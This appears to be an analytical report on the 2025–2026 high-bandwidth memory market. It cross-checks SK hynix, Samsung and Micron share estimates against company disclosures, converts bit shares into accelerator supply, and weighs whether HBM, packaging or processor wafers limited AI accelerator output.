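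Annual forecasts have the same problem. A post on an investors' forum, *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, lists Micron's HBM revenue over four fiscal quarters as $650 million, $1 billion, $1.5 billion and nearly $2 billion, or about $5.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in August 2025. If revenue stayed flat in the next quarter, the total for the 12 months to November 2025 would be about $6.5 billion, close to the consensus forecast of $6.6 billion. The forecast was therefore accurate if it covered roughly the calendar year, but much too high if it covered the fiscal year. S&P Global does not specify which year it used for Micron. If it used the fiscal year, the split of 57%, 25% and 18% combines different 12-month periods.

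### What SK hynix and Samsung disclosed

SK hynix said its HBM revenue more than doubled in 2025, according to Blocks and Files (2026). Digital Today's account of the company's January earnings call adds that sales of 12-high HBM3E rose sharply, but gives no amount for HBM. Without a figure for 2024, "more than doubled" cannot confirm a market share and can only rule out some combinations of 2024 and 2025 revenue. For example, if the consensus forecast of $20.7 billion for 2025 was right, SK hynix's HBM revenue in 2024 must have been below $10.4 billion.

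Samsung (2025) credited HBM3E and server storage drives for record memory sales in the third quarter. On its earnings call, it said its HBM sales volume had risen by a mid-80s percentage from the previous quarter (Financial News, 2025). This matches the 85% from ChinaFlashMarket and removes the main doubt about using that figure to test the 35% share that Reuters reported for Samsung.

Samsung's statement can also be used to estimate third-quarter bit shares, which Counterpoint has not clearly published. The estimate applies a growth rate to each supplier's second-quarter bit share from Counterpoint. Micron's rate is about 33%, based on the rise in its HBM revenue from $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion and assuming its prices held steady. SK hynix's rate is 8%, based on its reported high single-digit percentage rise in total DRAM bit sales and assuming its HBM grew at the same pace as its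 other DRAM.

| Supplier | Second quarter (units) | Assumed growth | Third quarter (units) | Estimated bit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 62 | 8% | 67.0 | 53% |
| Samsung | 17 | 85% | 31.5 | 25% |
| Micron | 21 | 33% | 27.9 | 22% |

SK hynix's growth rate is the weakest of these assumptions. Samsung's share would be 26% if SK hynix's HBM shipments did not grow, and 23.5% if they grew 20%. Samsung therefore probably shipped about a quarter of all HBM bits in the third quarter, well below the 35% that Reuters reported.

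### What company statements cannot test

No company statement gives Samsung's HBM revenue in dollars, so its revenue share can only be estimated from the research firms' figures. Samsung's volume growth helps check its bit share only if the estimate for the starting quarter is right. If Samsung's true bit share in the second quarter was 20%, an 85% rise in volume would lead to a higher third-quarter share that is equally consistent with the statement on the call.

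The companies do not publish HBM shipments in bits either, so the second-quarter shares of 62%, 21% and 17% cannot be checked directly. Analysts' estimates allow an indirect check. John Vinh, an analyst quoted in LaPedus's *SK Hynix Surpasses Samsung in DRAM Share*, put Micron's HBM capacity for 2025 at 4 billion to 4.5 billion Gb. A UBS forecast in *High-bandwidth memory demand set to surge in 2026 as AI powers up* puts HBM shipments at 17.1 billion Gb in 2026, up 35%, which implies 12.7 billion Gb in 2025. The article does not make clear whose shipments these are, but they are probably SK hynix's alone. If they were the whole market's, Micron's capacity would be about a third of the total, much more than any estimate of its share.

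On that reading, Micron could ship between 31% and 35% as many bits as SK hynix. The ratio is 34% using Counterpoint's second-quarter shares (21 ÷ 62) and 36% using TrendForce's projection (19 ÷ 52.3). Capacity sets an upper limit on shipments, so Micron's true ratio may have been lower. This check also leaves out Samsung.

The HBM market share in SK hynix's prospectus comes from IDC, and the company warns investors that it has not independently verified the market data it cites.

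## How to work out what the shares mean for accelerator supply

The number of accelerators a bit share can supply is that share times the total HBM shipped in the period, divided by the memory in one accelerator. Chip designers publish the memory per accelerator, but the total shipped has to come from analysts, and the available figures for 2025 differ by about a quarter.

### From bits to accelerators

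Estimates of the total for 2026 agree fairly well. TrendForce's *HBM Market Heats Up as Three Giants Clash* (2025) projected more than 30 billion Gb. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) equates 27.7 billion Gb with nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, which puts the total at about 35 billion. The UBS forecast in *High-bandwidth memory demand set to surge in 2026 as AI powers up* gave SK hynix around half of all bits. It also gave a figure of 17.1 billion Gb. If that figure covers SK hynix alone, the whole market is about 34 billion Gb, and the match with the other estimates is good evidence that it does. A news aggregator carried a later UBS forecast of 32.9 billion Gb.

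The total for 2025 is less certain. UBS's figure of 32.9 billion Gb for 2026 was an 88% increase, which implies about 17.5 billion Gb in 2025. An estimate based on prices is higher, at about 22 billion Gb. UBS's earlier forecast had SK hynix earning $32.7 billion from 17.1 billion Gb in 2026, or $1.91 per Gb. That price was 18.5% above 2025's, so the 2025 price was about $1.61. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Micron's estimate that the whole HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025, which would buy about 22 billion Gb at SK hynix's price.

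SK hynix's price in 2025 = $1.91 ÷ 1.185 = $1.61 per Gb
Total HBM in 2025 = $35 billion ÷ $1.61 = about 22 billion Gb

This calculation assumes that all three suppliers charged about the same and that UBS forecast prices correctly. Customers' inventory may also explain part of the gap, since sales include memory they bought but did not yet need.

For the memory in one accelerator, NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM3E on Blackwell Ultra, in eight 12-high stacks. That is 2,304 Gb. With the lower total, one percentage point of the year's bits is worth:

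1% × 17.5 billion Gb = 175 million Gb
175 million ÷ 2,304 = about 76,000 accelerators

| Total HBM in 2025 | One percentage point | Accelerators with 288 GB (Blackwell Ultra) | Accelerators with 192 GB (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion Gb | 175 million Gb | 76,000 | 114,000 |
| 22 billion Gb | 220 million Gb | 95,000 | 143,000 |

Counterpoint's shares are quarterly. At the lower total, one percentage point of a single quarter's bits is enough for about 19,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, roughly a fourth as many as a point of the full year's bits.

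The conversion assumes that no memory is lost, that none goes into stock and that all of it goes into one product, but each assumption can be wrong. If 5% of finished packages were faulty and their memory was wasted, 76,000 accelerators would become 72,000. Nvidia and AMD also hold memory and part-finished chips in stock for later sale. Even without stock there is a delay, which Epoch AI assumes is at least eight weeks between HBM going into the package and the accelerator shipping. On that assumption, much of the HBM sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 ended up in accelerators sold in 2026.

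### Whose memory went into which accelerators

The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification* put SK hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM3E purchases at 75% in September 2025, when Micron was the only other established supplier.

When AMD launched its MI350 series in June 2025, it said that the 288 GB of HBM3E on each accelerator came from Samsung and Micron, according to KED Global's *Samsung supplies HBM3E to AMD’s new accelerators* (2025). TechInsights' physical analysis, *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025), confirms that one of these products uses Samsung's 12-high memory. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims 'No.1 Spot in Memory Market' from SK Hynix* called Samsung virtually the only supplier of 12-high HBM3E to AMD. AMD's statement that Micron also supplied some is better evidence than that description,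 but it does not give each company's share.

Estimates of who supplies the HBM for Google's TPUs conflict. Google gets this memory through the chip designer Broadcom. Industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025) said Samsung provided more than 60% of the year's supply, trailing SK hynix in the first half and overtaking it in the second. Two days later, TrendForce's *Samsung HBM4 Reportedly Beats Expectations in Broadcom Test* (2025) relayed estimates that the two companies had supplied similar volumes. Both accounts have Samsung gaining share, whereas UBS had expected SK hynix to be the main or sole supplier for the in-house chips of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

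The December report also says Samsung offered Google larger volumes at lower prices than SK hynix did. This supports the idea that Samsung's low revenue per bit in 2025 came partly from discounts as well as from older products.

These estimates are not fully consistent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows Nvidia using more than 75% of the world's HBM, by value, at the end of 2025. If SK hynix still supplied 75% of Nvidia's HBM, its sales to Nvidia alone were more than 56% of the market. Counterpoint's table of September 2026 puts SK hynix's total share of HBM revenue at 57% for the fourth quarter of 2025, which would leave almost nothing for its sales to Google. Either one of the estimates is too high or SK hynix's share of Nvidia's orders had fallen by then.

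### Why one supplier's bits cannot simply replace another's

Each accelerator is designed for a particular kind of HBM stack. Eight 8-high HBM3E stacks hold 192 GB, less than Blackwell Ultra needs, so a supplier that can make only 8-high stacks cannot supply it, however many bits it ships. Samsung's HBM3E for Google was mostly 8-high.

Accelerator supply also depends on memory speed. For HBM4, Nvidia asked suppliers for 10 Gb per second on each pin. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) suggested that Nvidia might drop the upgrade if it cost too much or reduced supply, or might use different suppliers for different product tiers. By March 2026 the target was about 11 Gb per second, and Chiam and colleagues placed Micron behind SK hynix and Samsung in meeting it.

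Samsung's 12-high HBM3E shows how long qualification can take. Samsung had been sending HBM to Nvidia since 2023, and in February 2024 it sent samples of the new 36 GB stack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Secures Major Client, Restores Prestige in Both Memory and Non-Memory Sectors*. The samples had problems with heat and yield. SK hynix began producing its own 12-high version in volume in September 2024, and Micron followed in early 2025.

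Samsung's new semiconductor chief, Jun Young-hyun, met Nvidia's management in early 2025 and then ordered a redesign of the DRAM dies, according to TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025). In May, Samsung reportedly passed Nvidia's test of the bare dies but still had to pass a test of the full package. Securities analysts cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) said Samsung failed for a third time in June, with a retest due in September.

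Korean newspapers began reporting Nvidia's approval on 19 September 2025, 19 months after Samsung developed the product, but Aju News reported that Samsung had only completed its own wafer tests and was still waiting for Nvidia. On 30 October, Samsung said it was selling HBM3E to "all related customers", without naming them. An industry source in KrASIA's *Samsung shakes off AI memory woes* said Samsung had passed and was supplying Nvidia in small amounts. Samsung declined to comment.

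Samsung's HBM shipments rose by about 85% in the third quarter, but the earliest reported date for Nvidia's approval was less than two weeks before the quarter ended. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have gone to other customers, such as AMD and Google. Samsung's higher market share did little to increase Nvidia's supply that quarter, except perhaps by freeing more of SK hynix's output for Nvidia.

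### How much SK hynix and its largest customer depend on each other

In the first half of 2025, SK hynix earned 10.89 trillion won, or 27% of its revenue, from its largest customer, reportedly Nvidia. According to TrendForce, no customer reached 10% of SK hynix's revenue in 2023, and Nvidia contributed about 10.9 trillion won, or 16%, in all of 2024.

This customer's share of SK hynix's HBM revenue was much larger than 27%. If DRAM made up 80% of SK hynix's revenue and HBM 40% of its DRAM revenue, as earlier estimates suggest, HBM brought in about 12.8 trillion won in the half-year. The customer would account for 85% of that if it bought only HBM. It probably bought other memory too, so its actual share was probably lower.

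Nvidia depended on SK hynix to a similar degree. It got 75% of its HBM3E from SK hynix and the rest from Micron, so without SK hynix it would have needed four times as much from Micron.

### What it would take to replace a supplier

The same calculation for the whole market uses the bit shares for the second quarter of 2025. To replace one supplier, the other two must raise their combined output by that supplier's share divided by their combined share.

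| Supplier lost | Bit share | Increase needed from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 62% | 163% (62 ÷ 38) |
| Micron | 21% | 27% (21 ÷ 79) |
| Samsung | 17% | 20% (17 ÷ 83) |

The result for SK hynix is sensitive to the share used. With TrendForce's lower projection of 52.3% for the year, Samsung and Micron would need to grow by 110%.

Even 110% would be hard to achieve quickly. Samsung and Micron's combined shipments, estimated from company statements, grew by 56% in the three months to the third quarter, including Samsung's recovery from a very weak start. Further growth would need more DRAM wafers, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Samsung reportedly had room for new lines at its Pyeongtaek site. Micron had only about a third of the HBM wafer capacity of its Korean rivals, according to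 the Yonhap News report that TrendForce cites.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a common measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares:

62² + 21² + 17² = 3,844 + 441 + 289 = 4,574

A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal suppliers score 3,333. A score of 4,574 corresponds to about 2.2 equal suppliers (10,000 ÷ 4,574). TrendForce's projected shares give a score of 3,920.

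The index is calculated as if every supplier's HBM could replace every other's, which was not true. For Nvidia's HBM3E alone, the score in September 2025 was about 6,250 (75² + 25²). The index also doesn't measure spare capacity, the concentration of buyers, or location. South Korean companies shipped 79% of the bits, so a war or an export ban there could interrupt two of the three suppliers at once.

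Suppliers can have very different shares even when all of them are approved. Nvidia certified all three companies for HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, but early estimates put SK hynix's share of the memory for Nvidia's Rubin generation at 60% to 70% and Samsung's at 20% to 30%.

### Whether HBM was what limited accelerator output

SK hynix's high share makes it important to accelerator supply but does not show that HBM was the bottleneck. An accelerator also needs a processor, advanced packaging and a data centre with power. If any of these is scarcer than memory, extra HBM goes into stock. Shares also measure sales, not production capacity. Samsung's 85% increase in one quarter must have come from capacity or stock that was not reflected in its 17% share.

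Epoch AI finds that the main limit on accelerator supply in late 2024 and early 2025 was CoWoS packaging, the process in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins processors and HBM on an interposer. TSMC's CoWoS capacity then grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and HBM became the tighter limit during 2025.

Part of Epoch AI's evidence is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. The four could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM. These shares alone don't prove a shortage of HBM, because accelerators are almost the only use for it and their designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by the value of sales, so its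 figure leaves out unused capacity. Suppliers' reports that they had sold out, and customers' reported offers to pay for new SK hynix production lines, are stronger evidence of a shortage.

In early 2026, it was less clear whether HBM was limiting accelerator supply. TrendForce found in February that HBM supply and demand were converging, because delays to new AI chips and a build-up of stock had slowed growth. If accelerators are late for other reasons, HBM isn't limiting their supply.

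Other evidence from those months pointed to processors as the constraint. On TSMC's fourth-quarter earnings call in January, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked cloud companies about power for their data centres. Stratechery quotes him as saying that they had planned for it years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei also said TSMC was converting older production lines to its 3-nanometre process, N3 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Chiam and colleagues likewise considered N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, followed by memory, and thought packaging was easing. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* argued instead that CoWoS packaging was still the binding limit and would not ease before 2028.

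Chiam and colleagues also estimate that moving a quarter of smartphone makers' N3 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs in 2026. At 288 GB each, these would need 1.6 billion Gb of HBM, or about 5% of the year's total. If suppliers had already committed all their HBM, there would have been no memory for the extra GPUs.

HBM supply seems to have tightened again during 2026. In June, TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) described rising HBM3E contract prices and repeated upward revisions to shipment forecasts. In September, its *3Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) reported that tight supply was shifting pricing power towards suppliers. These findings supersede the one from February. TrendForce still expected average HBM prices to dip in 2026 before rising sharply in 2027. That is compatible with a shortage, because much of the HBM sold in 2026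 was sold at prices agreed earlier.

In October 2026, SK hynix predicted that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). As a seller, it benefits when customers believe such a forecast, so its long-term agreements, which cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, are firmer evidence. That capacity includes ordinary DRAM, which was also scarce. The article also mentions continuing bottlenecks in data centre construction, so more HBM would not necessarily have put more accelerators into use.

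### What the shares leave out about China

Counterpoint's market shares don't include Chinese companies, but this probably makes little difference for world supply. If Chinese companies had shipped 3 units of HBM for every 100 from the three established makers, SK hynix's share would have been 60% instead of 62%.

The omission matters much more for China's own accelerators. US export controls cut Chinese companies off from most foreign HBM, leaving them dependent on domestic production and existing stock, which was large. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion, or 4% of the 2025 world market. These stacks count towards Samsung's share for 2024, but Chinese companies could have built accelerators with them in 2025 or later.

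Chinese production was likely to grow slowly. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026) found that restrictions on manufacturing equipment were holding Chinese memory makers back. 박 (2026), in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*, reports that a TechInsights executive expected CXMT to use most of its new capacity for ordinary DRAM for now. Another executive at the firm expected 97% of HBM demand in 2026 to come from the United States. That figure does not show how many more accelerators Chinese companies would have built if they could have bought the memory.
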